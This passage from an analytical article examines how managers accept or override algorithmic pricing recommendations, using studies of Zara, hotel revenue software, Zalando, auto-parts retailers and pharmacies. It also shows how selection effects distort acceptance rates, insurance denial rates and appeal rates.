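Workload also affected how often managers departed from the tool, but in opposite directions in company-owned and franchise countries. Managers had hundreds of prices to set each week, and Zara's rules required products that reached the same clearance price to keep sharing a price from then on. Marking €19.95 tops down to €14.95 could therefore merge them with the €14.95 tops and leave the manager with one fewer price to set. In the countries with company-owned stores, each additional price category within a product group made managers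 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the tool. In franchise countries, it made them 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for this was weaker.

Overwork might therefore raise or lower an acceptance rate. The franchise managers seem to have relied more on the software when they had more prices to set, while the managers of company-owned stores seem to have simplified the job themselves. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of company-owned stores, who all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of their colleagues.

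### Two changes to the screen

In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue score to the tool's screen to shift the managers' attention from stock to revenue. The score was clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. Adding it had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool's recommendations. A manager can't tell from a score of 43, for example, whether the sale is going well.

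In summer 2012, Zara put the manager's score from the same week of the previous year next to the current one. Franchise managers then followed the tool about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of company-owned stores. The increase was 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least before the change, while the quarter who had followed it most followed it 4.7 points less often. Some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

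Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. The comparison group was also imperfect, since the managers of company-owned stores had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. Revenue scores were higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, in line with the pilot, but other things could have changed in three years. Even after both changes, managers followed the tool less than 70 percent of the time on average.

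In the 2010 figures, the franchise managers overrode more than half of the recommendations, so they clearly weren't approving a list unread. But the override rate alone doesn't show that they caught the recommendations that were wrong, which good scrutiny would require. They were more likely to override when stock was selling slowly, and the tool already had the stock and sales figures. A manager who cut a price because of those figures was not correcting an oversight in the software, and would probably have cut the price whether the recommendation was good or bad.

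Some of the overrides may still have been right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat the recommended prices as revenue-maximizing, but those prices depend on a forecast, and a country manager might know about a local trend or a public holiday that the forecast left out. Their data also don't show what price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation, so some of the 61 percent who matched it may have been following the old rule as well.

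Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company where experts, like Zara's managers, often rejected a tool's recommendations. After a year, they were still overriding the inventory tool more than 80 percent of the time. An acceptance rate below 20 percent shows that the experts weren't approving everything, but not whether they were carefully correcting a bad tool or ignoring a good one.

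## Which recommendations people actually look at

Zara's figures covered the prices that managers left alone as well as the ones they cut. A company can instead calculate an acceptance rate from only the recommendations that somebody acted on. That rate describes only those cases, and if people choose which cases to act on, the others may be quite different.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studies nine European hotels that get price recommendations from the same revenue management company. Eight are at resorts and one is in a city. Each has about 50 rooms, and pricing takes up only a small part of the manager's week. The data cover about 14 months and almost 6 million observations. Each observation is the price, on a given day, of one type of room for one arrival date.

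A manager who logs in sees the recommended price of each room next to the current one. Accepting a set of recommendations takes one click, while choosing another price means opening a different screen and typing it in. The manager can also do nothing, which leaves the current price in place.

When managers changed a price, they set exactly the recommended figure 84 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time if the recommendation had moved by at least 10 percent since the last price change. The recommendation for a given room changed about once every 7 days, but managers changed the price only about once every 35, so these figures don't show that managers read through the list every day and agreed with nearly all of it.

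### A thousand prices on one day

A room-date is one room type on one arrival date, so a double room on March 20 and the same room on March 21 are two room-dates. On an average day in the study's main sample, managers changed the price of about 38 room-dates in every 1,000. They copied the recommendation for 32 of these, entered their own price for 6, and left the other 962 prices unchanged. The 84 percent figure is the 32 copied recommendations divided by the 38 price changes.

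The recommended price was often the one the hotel already charged, so a hotel that left its price alone wasn't always passing over a recommendation. Garcia and colleagues' regressions imply that for roughly 300 of the 1,000 room-dates, the recommendation had changed since the hotel last changed its price. Using that estimate, we can calculate three very different acceptance rates for the same day.

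| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, among prices the manager changed | 32 of 38 | 84% |
| Copies, among recommendations that had moved | 32 of about 300 | 11% |
| Prices that match the recommendation at the end of the day | about 730 of 1,000 | 73% |

The 11 percent figure understates how often people accept the software's recommendations because, as with RealPage's daily rents, each day a recommendation is left pending counts as another refusal. The 73 percent figure overstates it because most of the matches are prices that nobody changed.

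That leaves more than 250 room-dates with a new recommendation and an old price. The data don't show whether the manager rejected the new price or never saw it, but the timing of price changes suggests that managers often weren't looking. One hotel made 47 percent of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Wednesdays or Sundays. The recommendations changed much more evenly through the week, so the manager was probably doing other work on the days with few price changes.

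A manager can also copy several recommended prices in a single decision. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers about the same hotels, found that 52.2 percent of price changes came from managers accepting the recommendations for a room type for a whole week of arrival dates. If a manager accepts one such week with a click and then types in a price for one other night, seven of the eight logged price changes, or 88 percent, are copies, although the manager followed the software in one of two decisions.

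### Cases that began in agreement

The 84 percent figure also depends on which observations the researchers kept. Their main sample includes only cases in which the hotel's price started out equal to the recommendation, so any later gap reflects how the manager handled new information, not an earlier disagreement. The restriction also removes cases in which the hotel's past prices might have influenced the recommendations.

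This makes sense for studying how managers respond to new advice, but it leaves out the cases in which they had already departed from the advice. The main sample contains about 34 percent of all observations and 58 percent of all price changes. In the full sample, managers copied the recommendation in only 66.5 percent of their price changes. They also changed prices less often, at about 22 in every 1,000 a day, and 15 of those changes copied the recommendation.

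If both averages give every price change the same weight, managers copied only about 42 percent of the time in the excluded cases. The choice of sample also affects how often prices seem to change. A daily rate of 38 in 1,000 means one change every 26 days, and a rate of 22 in 1,000 means one every 45 days. Garcia and colleagues give a figure between these, 35 days.

The hotels are also a selected group. The researchers chose hotels with substantial experience of the software, so the sample excludes those that tried it and soon stopped using it.

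### Why managers copy the largest changes most often

Managers are less suspicious of large changes than of small ones. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which a manager's attention takes effort.

They divide the best price change for a room into three parts. The software calculates the first from its data on bookings, events, weather and competitors. The second reflects what the manager knows as soon as she thinks about the room, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave. She can discover the third only by working through the price carefully.

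The manager first sees the current price and the recommendation, and she knows how busy she is. If she decides the price isn't worth her attention, it stays the same. If she does pay attention, she recalls what she already knows about the room. She can then copy the recommendation with one click, or think more and set the price she considers best. She copies when the loss she expects from a mistaken price is smaller than the burden of thinking more. In the pooled estimates, the burden of thinking more is about ten times that of paying attention.

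Suppose a manager receives 100 small and 100 large recommended price changes, half of each on quiet days and half on busy days. On quiet days she looks at all of them and copies 80 percent of each size. On busy days she looks only at the large ones and copies them all, because she has no time to work out a better price. Of the changes she looked at, she copied 40 of 50 small ones (80 percent) and 90 of 100 large ones (90 percent). Her copying rate is higher for large changes, even though she copies both sizes at the same rate on quiet days, the only days she looks at both.

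The model also includes an opposing effect, because copying a very large recommendation can mean making a very large mistake. In these hotels, the effect of busy days seems to be stronger. But managers usually didn't act right away even on large changes. When the recommendation had moved by at least 10 percent, managers changed about 143 prices in 1,000 on a given day, matching the recommendation in about 136 cases, and left 857 alone. The 95 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how managers would have judged most of the large changes on the day they appeared.

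Under this model, a manager who copies a recommendation has at least thought about the room, and she would have typed in another price if she had known something important enough. Copying therefore isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. Some evidence from the hotels supports this. In about 9,000 observations, the recommendation had moved so far that the researchers thought both sides regarded it as a mistake. No manager followed any of these recommendations, and the software typically reversed the change afterwards.

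Managers may have recognized these mistakes, or the software may have corrected some of them before anyone logged in. These refusals are the best sign in the data that managers were catching errors, but they don't affect the copying rate. Leaving the price alone doesn't count as a price change, so they appear in neither the 84 percent nor the 95 percent.

### Recommendations that exaggerate

In the model, the vendor also has a reason to recommend something other than the best price. The vendor advertises its customers' revenue gains, so it wants hotels to update their prices often. The software can change a price effortlessly, but the manager has to take time to do it. The vendor can get her attention sooner by making the old price look more out of date than it is. But if it exaggerates too much, she will copy a bad price and the hotel will lose revenue.

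Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerate price changes by a factor of 1.2. If the software's information supports raising a room's price from €100 to €110, the software recommends €112.

The researchers had no access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from what managers did. When managers typed in their own prices, they changed the price by an average of 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change the software recommended. If managers were only undoing the exaggeration, the software would have to be exaggerating its recommended changes by a factor of about 1.39, or 1 divided by 0.72.

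But managers are most likely to type in a price when their own knowledge contradicts the recommendation. If the software recommends a large increase and the manager knows that a local festival has been canceled, she will type in a lower price. If she knows nothing unusual, she will probably copy the recommended price. The manual prices therefore overrepresent disagreements, and after adjusting for this, the researchers get 1.2.

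A similar discount could have other causes. For example, the software might overreact to a few early bookings, and experienced managers might have learned to expect this. The recommended changes would then be too large, but the vendor would not be exaggerating them on purpose.

### Would the hotels do better without the managers?

Garcia and colleagues used their model to simulate letting the software set prices by itself. They measured how much the hotels lose by not charging the best price. With managers using the recommendations, as they do now, this loss is only 1 to 2 percent smaller than if nobody ever changed a price. If the software set the prices, the loss would be 4 to 36 percent smaller, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and the rest from ending the exaggeration and saving the managers' effort.

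The size of this gain follows directly from the way the model divides up information. Let σx, σy and σz be the standard deviations of the three parts of the best price change: what the software knows, what the manager knows at once, and what she could find out by thinking. Software that sets prices by itself removes the part of the loss that comes from x and leaves the rest:

Share of the loss removed = σx² / (σx² + σy² + σz²)

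The 4 to 36 percent is the software's estimated share of all the information about the best price. The estimate of σx is 0.032 at both the hotel with the smallest gain and the hotel with the largest. The gains differ because the manager of the hotel with the smallest gain seems to know a great deal that the software doesn't. The estimates of σy and σz are 0.092 and 0.126 at that hotel, compared with 0.026 and 0.035 at the other.

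The formula can't produce a negative number because the researchers assume that whatever the software contributes is accurate. The simulation therefore could never have found delegation to be worse than leaving all prices alone. If half of the variance in the software's signal were noise, its prices would add as much error as they removed, and delegation would gain nothing. Garcia and colleagues argue that a vendor whose customers copy its recommendations so often has good reason to give uncertain signals less weight. This is plausible, but the data don't show how well the vendor does so.

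The result could also be too low. The researchers infer what managers know largely from the prices they typed in, which make up about 12,000 of the 76,000 price changes in the main sample, and assume those prices reflect real knowledge. If hotel managers sometimes follow a poor rule of thumb, as Zara's did, they know less than the researchers estimate, and the software's share of the information is larger.

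The earlier paper on these hotels points in that direction. To estimate how guests respond to prices, it assumed that the software had all the demand information that managers had, since the vendor trained managers to pass on local news. In the later model, the software has less than a third of the information about the best price when the nine hotels are pooled. Both could be right if what managers know and the software doesn't is mostly about things other than demand, such as costs. If it isn't, delegation could be worth much more than 36 percent.

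Garcia and colleagues also estimated the model without assuming that the vendor chooses the level of exaggeration that suits it best. The gains from delegation still ranged from about 3 to 36 percent, but the estimates for individual hotels changed a lot. One fell from 16.5 to 6.6 percent, and another rose from 8 to 18 percent. A hotel owner would need a more stable estimate to decide whether to hand over pricing.

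Managers may also have had good reason to leave some prices alone, because guests can resent prices that keep changing. Garcia and colleagues doubt that this explains much. Guests can't tell whether a manager copied a price or typed it, yet managers behave as if typing were much more work.

Recommendations changed several times as often as prices did, which shows without a model that prices go out of date. How much money this cost the hotels is much less certain. The researchers fitted the model to patterns in prices and recommendations, not to bookings or profits, so the simulation doesn't measure what hotels earned when they followed the software or when they didn't.

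### Sending only the exceptions to people

The hotel managers chose which prices to look at, but a company can also make that choice for its reviewers, with a setting like RealPage's auto-accept. Garcia and colleagues mention pricing companies that ask for a person's approval only when a recommendation falls outside an agreed price range. The acceptance rate can rise or fall depending on which recommendations go to people, even if the way people judge them stays the same.

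Suppose the software makes 900 routine recommendations and 100 unusual ones. A reviewer who sees them all accepts 882 of the routine ones and 60 of the unusual ones, for an acceptance rate of 94 percent. If the company then automates the routine cases, the reviewer sees only the unusual ones, and the rate drops to 60 percent. The reviewer looks much more independent but is making the same judgments about the unusual cases. The software also applies 18 routine recommendations that the reviewer would have changed.

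The effect would be the opposite at the hotels. If the software applied small changes automatically and showed managers only changes of 10 percent or more, the copying rate among the prices managers changed would rise from 84 to 95 percent, assuming they kept behaving as they do now.

Filtering out obvious mistakes also raises the acceptance rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects those 50 and accepts the other 95 percent. The company then installs a filter that blocks 40 of the wrong ones before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer now accepts 950 of the remaining 960, or about 99 percent, and still catches every error that gets through.

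American health insurers change their own approval rates in a similar way. Many require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing certain treatments. Some have gold card programs that exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. The health policy organization KFF points out in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that an insurer that does this a lot may report a lower approval rate, because its figures no longer include the doctors whose requests it approves most often. If half of the requests come from doctors with a 98 percent approval rate and half from doctors with an 88 percent rate, the overall rate is 93 percent. Exempting the first group lowers it to 88 percent, although the insurer has become less strict.

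### The few insurance denials that patients appeal

Appeals against insurers show how far a selected group of cases can differ from the rest. In a Minnesota class action, patients accuse UnitedHealth Group of using an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care to elderly people. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knows the algorithm has "a 90% error rate." According to Healthcare Dive, the lawsuit bases this figure on denials that patients appealed, more than 90 percent of which were reversed.

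The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal denied claims. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 denials that weren't appealed might include thousands of errors or hardly any, and we can't tell which from the reversal rate. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage, and the case was ongoing in September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

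The same problem appears across the whole market. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. These plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

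At those rates, every 1,000 denials lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals, and 885 go unchallenged. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or a doctor willing to argue it, so the reversals don't show that four out of five of all denials were wrong. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, either, since the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied.

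Finding out how many denials were wrong requires examining cases that patients didn't choose. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. From these reviews, the investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them.

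In the same year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of those, or at least 6 of every 100 denials. If all of these reversals corrected real mistakes, and the random sample's 13 percent error rate applied to the whole year, then about 7 of the 92 or 93 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. The error rate would be about 8 percent among the denials that people accepted and 80 percent among the ones they appealed. This is a rough estimate, because insurers may reverse a denial for reasons that the investigators wouldn't have counted as errors.

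A low appeal rate doesn't always go with a high reversal rate. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, where people buy their own insurance, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of those denials, and insurers upheld about two thirds of the ones they appealed. These claims are for treatment that patients have already received, and insurers often deny them for administrative reasons.

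The prospect of outside review can also affect the reversal rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to check their denials more closely at the first appeal. Two insurers whose initial decisions were equally good could therefore have different reversal rates if only one of them expected an outside review.

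## Field experiments on the results of overriding prices

Doctors can check an insurance denial against the patient's medical file. But if a manager overrides a recommended price of €100 and charges €80, the shop has no record that shows what its profit would have been at €100.

The shop's profit on products whose recommended prices it kept is a poor substitute because, as with rents, managers don't override at random.

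### Why accepted prices are a bad comparison

A hypothetical online shoe shop has 1,000 styles, each with a recommended price of €100. The manager thinks 100 of them look dated and cuts those to €80.

| | Average profit per style at €100 | Average profit per style at €80 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 styles the manager left alone | €500 | Unknown |
| 100 styles the manager discounted | €250 (nobody sees this) | €300 |

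The shop's records show that the discounted styles earned €300 each and the others €500, so the overrides seem to have cost €200 per style. In fact they gained €50 per style, because dated shoes would have earned only €250 at full price. The gap in the records combines the effect of the override with a difference that was already there:

€300 − €500 = (€300 − €250) + (€250 − €500)

The first bracket is the effect of the override, a gain of €50. The second is selection, a difference of €250 that hides the gain. Selection can also make managers' overrides look better than they are. If managers override only the prices of bestsellers, the overridden products will earn more than the rest even if every override loses money.

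The shop can solve this by blocking overrides at random. The manager proposes discounts as usual, but a computer gives each one a 50% chance of being blocked. Fifty dated styles stay at €100 and fifty go down to €80. Because chance decides which discounts are blocked, the blocked styles earn roughly what the discounted ones would have earned at full price. The shop compares €250 with €300 and gets the right answer, apart from random variation.

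Even with years of sales data, a company may be unable to estimate the missing profit without an experiment. In *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) analyzed an experiment in which a grocery retailer in the American Midwest charged 389,890 random prices across 82 stores. They found that the price changes in typical supermarket data were not enough to work out how strongly customers respond to prices.

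### Zalando's managers and their discounts

In two experiments, Zalando, a European online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, randomly blocked its managers' price overrides. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Every week, Zalando's software forecasts how well each product would sell in each country at 15 different discounts. It then picks a discount between 0 and 70 percent to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. The software's price takes effect unless someone overrides it, so a manager who does nothing accepts the new price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) contrasts this with the hotel software that Garcia and colleagues studied, which only recommends prices, so the old price stays in place unless a manager changes it.

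Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, override the software's prices. They can only lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve the discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounting suits the country but don't assess individual prices.

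Managers overrode about 7 percent of daily prices, which implies an acceptance rate of about 93 percent. But an average product category contains around 39,000 products, so the managers can't have considered most of the prices they accepted.

The overridden products brought in about 15 percent of revenue but only 7 percent of profit, so a euro of sales on them earned less than half as much profit as a euro of sales on the others. Concluding from this that the overrides were a disaster would repeat the shoe shop's mistake.

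### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

Zalando first tested blocking overrides in a pilot limited to those it expected to be least valuable, because blocking good ones could have been expensive. Its software predicted the profit margin at its own price and at the manager's price. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference and included only the half whose predicted margins compared worst with those at the software's price. The pilot covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The category managers didn't know about it, so they had no reason to change the discounts they proposed.

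The researchers randomized groups of similar products rather than individual products. If Zalando had blocked the discount on one black boot and allowed it on a nearly identical boot, customers might have switched to the cheaper boot. That shift in sales would have exaggerated the effect of blocking. The researchers also compared each group with its own results before the experiment. If daily profit rose by €3 per product in the blocked group and by €1 in the other, they would attribute the €2 difference to the blocking.

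Blocking these overrides cut sales by 65 percent and revenue by 60 percent, but raised profit by 237 percent. Huelden and colleagues describe the increase in prices as 30 percent, but their estimate is in logarithms and corresponds to an increase of about 36 percent.

### How profit can rise by 237 percent

The 237 percent is the change in profit caused by blocking overrides, divided by the profit the same products would have made with them. When that profit is close to zero, a modest gain in euros becomes a huge percentage.

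A hypothetical jacket costs a retailer €38. At the manager's price of €40, the retailer sells 100 and makes a profit of €200. At the software's price of €52, it sells only 35 but makes €490, which is 145 percent more. If the jacket had cost €39, profit would have risen 355 percent, from €100 to €455. The gain in euros is similar in the two cases (€290 and €355), but the percentage gain more than doubles.

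So the pilot shows that these discounts had eliminated most or all of the profit on the products concerned. It doesn't show that Zalando could more than triple its profits by ignoring its managers.

The starting profit may even have been negative. Huelden and colleagues divide by its absolute value, so an increase of 237 percent could mean a change from a profit of €100 to a profit of €337, or from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137. When they split the pilot's overrides into a better and a worse group, the two groups' expected profits had opposite signs, so one group was losing money at the managers' prices.

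The split also supports the ranking. The gain from blocking was 58 percent smaller for the better group than for the worse one.

### Blocking every override

Zalando's main experiment covered its whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries, or around 5 million product-country pairs. For 13 days, the company blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had proposed and approved discounts for about 7 percent of the pairs.

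The table shows how blocking affected the products with overrides. The ranges in the last row are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Pilot, worse half of overrides | Main experiment, all overrides | Main experiment, worse half | Main experiment, better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
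| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +236.5% | −12.7% | +10.5% | −32.1% |
| Range for profit | +178% to +295% | −29% to +4% | −9% to +30% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all the overrides reduced profit by an estimated 12.7 percent, which was not statistically significant. The range runs from a large loss to a small gain, so the result does not show that blocking had no effect, and if anything it favors the managers' overrides. A simpler calculation, which compares the two groups only during the experiment, puts the loss at about 30 percent, at the edge of significance. The 12.7 percent estimate is better because the blocked products had also earned less before the experiment, probably by chance.

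The better half of the overrides clearly made money. Blocking them reduced profit by 32 percent, so a product that would have earned €100 earned €68. Compared with the €68 earned at the software's price, the managers' overrides had raised profit by 47 percent.

The result for the worse half is harder to reconcile with the pilot, which targeted the same half of the ranking. Blocking raised profit by 237 percent in the pilot and by 10.5 percent in the main experiment, where the increase could easily be due to chance. The pilot's discounts were much deeper, judging by how far prices rose when Zalando blocked them, and its products were earning little or nothing. The two experiments also took place at different times and covered different numbers of countries. Zalando might well gain by permanently blocking the overrides its software ranks lowest, but the pilot is a poor guide to the size of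 that gain.

Across the whole range, including products that nobody had tried to discount, profit was 3.6 percent lower with blocking, which was also not significant. The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on total profit, because products with overrides normally earn only about 7 percent of Zalando's profit. A 12.7 percent loss on them would reduce the total by less than 1 percent.

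### Why some overrides worked

One weakness of the managers' discounts was that they were the same in every country. A discount needed to clear sandals in Sweden in September may be unnecessary in Spain. When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts varied more between countries, as one would expect if the software adapted them to local demand.

Huelden and colleagues think many of the good overrides worked because managers could change prices by more than the software could. Zalando limits how much its software can change a price from one week to the next, in case a forecast is badly wrong. A manager who is confident a coat has gone out of fashion can ignore that limit. In the better half of the ranking, the software's predictions were also relatively favorable to the manager's price.

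If this explanation is right, some of the managers' value came from having permission to make large price cuts rather than from having information the software lacked. The experiments so far can't separate the two, but Zalando could measure the effect of the permission by relaxing the software's limits for a random set of products and not letting managers change those prices.

### Two weeks in the life of a coat

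A discount sells stock now that a retailer would otherwise have to sell later. In the jacket example, the software's price left 65 more jackets unsold than the manager's did. If the retailer later sells them all at €52, it makes another €910, and the manager's discount was an even bigger mistake than it first seemed. If it has to clear them at €25, it loses €845, and the manager was right.

Huelden and colleagues measured profit during the experiments and don't say whether their measure accounts for the future value of unsold stock. Zalando's managers said in interviews that they often discount products to deal with overstocking, so the results may understate the value of overrides that would have paid off at the end of the season.

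Overrides can also affect later recommendations. Charles River Associates' *human in the loop dynamic pricing* points out that they change the sales data that pricing software learns from. If a manager tries a price that the software would never have chosen, the resulting sales provide evidence about demand at that price. The benefit, or the harm if the data are misleading, could appear long after a two-week experiment ends.

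Prices showed a small sign of adjustment within the 13 days. Blocking the discounts raised prices on the products concerned, but prices across the whole treatment group ended up about 0.3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Huelden and colleagues believe the software was lowering other prices to keep the overall level in balance. This adjustment might become larger if Zalando abolished overrides permanently.

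Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. They had access to data that outsiders rarely get, but they were also evaluating their employer's software and proposing a new use for one of its tools, so they had some reason to favor the tool. The main experiment's results are not very favorable to the software, though, since they show managers adding a lot of profit on some products. The paper gives only relative effects for sales, revenue and profit, so outsiders can't work out the amounts in euros.

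### Overrides of a car parts tool

A longer experiment, at an American retailer of replacement car parts, was about which products to stock rather than what to charge. Software flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who decide what the stores carry, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the merchants' judgment by having the company ignore their overrides in randomly selected stores. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

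The average combines opposite effects for new and older products. The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for parts that were new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

The software had little sales history for new parts, but the merchants had other sources. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. These manufacturers also supply the retailer, so a merchant can ask them which new parts are selling. A company that looked only at the 5.77 percent might take away the merchants' right to override, and would lose the benefit of this information.

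Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another experiment with Dayton Steele at a spare parts chain and got the opposite overall result. The merchants could change the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm made the final decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with full automation.

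The merchants intervened often in both experiments. They rejected more than half of the recommendations in the experiment where overriding lost money, and changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products in the other, where it made money. No one could have told from these rates alone which group was helping.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, divides the products in the later experiment into ten equal groups by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top two groups accounted for 97 percent of the net gain. In three of the lower groups, the merchants' changes seem to have reduced profit.

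Forecasts are easier to judge than prices because, once the sales are in, a company can check whether the software's forecast or the merchant's was closer. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets made this comparison for about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. They found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. But better forecasts don't always bring more profit, as the spare parts experiment also showed. For example, a large error in the forecast for a cheap bolt may cost less than a small one for an expensive gearbox.

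### Pharmacists who raised their prices

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024) studies a trial at a Chinese pharmacy chain that normally set its prices at headquarters. For the last four months of 2018, the chain let managers at ten stores change the prices of 48 over-the-counter drugs within set limits. The managers received a share of their store's revenue, so they had good reason to get the prices right.

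For the first two months they changed very little. Then they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by an average of 5.7 percent, and sales of those drugs fell by 7.5 percent. The researchers estimated that revenue fell by 28.7 percent as a result. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 5.7 percent higher price and 7.5 percent fewer sales would normally reduce revenue by only about 2 percent. The statistical treatment of days with no sales might explain the difference. I trust the direction of the revenue result more than its size.

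The researchers compared the 48 drugs with similar drugs whose prices headquarters still controlled in the same stores, rather than blocking individual price changes at random. The final comparison was small, with 71 combinations of drug and store in which managers had discretion. The managers saw past average prices, not a new recommendation for each drug. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving managers discretion, which is a slightly different question from whether they are right to reject particular recommendations.

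Iris Wang, one of the researchers, said in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that managers can immediately see how a higher price affects their margin but can't easily see how many customers it will drive away. An online experiment with 190 people supports this explanation. Participants raised prices by an average of 5.6 percent when they had to click to see information about competitors and customers' price sensitivity, and by 3.6 percent when that information was already on the screen.

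Zara's managers cut prices too readily because unsold stock was prominent on their screens, while the pharmacy managers raised prices because the margin was easier to see. In both cases, the prominence of certain information seems to have affected the direction of the managers' errors.

Experienced pharmacy managers caused no significant loss of sales or revenue. This could mean they had learned how customers respond to prices. But with so few stores, the result isn't good evidence that they priced as well as headquarters.

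### Showing salespeople a price

A company can also randomize whether employees see a recommendation. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did this at an American metals retailer where salespeople quote a price for each order. They built a model of each salesperson's past pricing, which applied that person's habits more consistently than the person did. For eight working days, the retailer's system showed the model's price for a random selection of quotes, and the salespeople could use it, adjust it or ignore it.

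Profit was 11 percent higher on the quotes with a recommendation, or $10.95 more for each product a customer asked about. This is good evidence that seeing the recommendations helped. It doesn't show whether the salespeople were right to depart from the recommendations when they did, because nobody randomly replaced their final prices with the model's.

To compare people with full automation, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer had to estimate how customers would have responded to prices they never received. They calculated that always using the model's price would have earned 4.9 percent more than the salespeople did, and that sending unusual orders to the salespeople and the rest to the model would have earned 7.8 percent more.

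### An estimate for car loans

*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, is an observational study of more than 2.1 million approved loans from an American lender that worked through car dealers. The lender gave the dealer an interest rate for each customer, and the dealer could negotiate a different one within limits. Excluding subsidized loans, where dealers had little freedom to negotiate, dealers changed the rate about 60 percent of the time.

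The researchers estimated that profit would have been about 11 percent lower without the dealers' changes, and that rates calculated centrally to maximize profit could have earned 20 percent more than the lender's actual arrangement did. Both estimates come from a model of how customers respond to interest rates.

Building this model required correcting for a version of the selection problem. Dealers tend to charge higher rates to customers they sense will accept them. The records therefore contain many customers who accepted high rates, which makes customers in general look less sensitive to rates than they are. Without the correction, the model implied that a 1 percent increase in the rate (from 5 to 5.05 percent, for example) would reduce the share of low-risk customers taking a loan by 0.38 percent. With the correction, the reduction was 1.10 percent. The interest rates that the uncorrected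 model calculated to be most profitable averaged around 30 percent.

To make the correction, Phillips and colleagues used the average rates on similar loans in other regions to help predict what each customer would have been offered without negotiation. They treated the difference between this prediction and the actual rate as the dealer's own adjustment. They checked the method on an online lender that didn't allow negotiation, where the correction made no significant difference. This supports their explanation but can't rule out every other reason some customers got higher rates.

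The 20 percent is the less certain of the two estimates. The researchers used a model both to calculate the best rates and to predict how well they would do, so a mistake about customers could have affected both steps. The calculated rates were often at the upper limit the researchers had set, two percentage points above the lender's rate. One of the three researchers worked for Nomis Solutions, a pricing software company. Borrowers would have paid more, since the average rate in the final year of the data would have risen from 6.75 to 7.72 percent.

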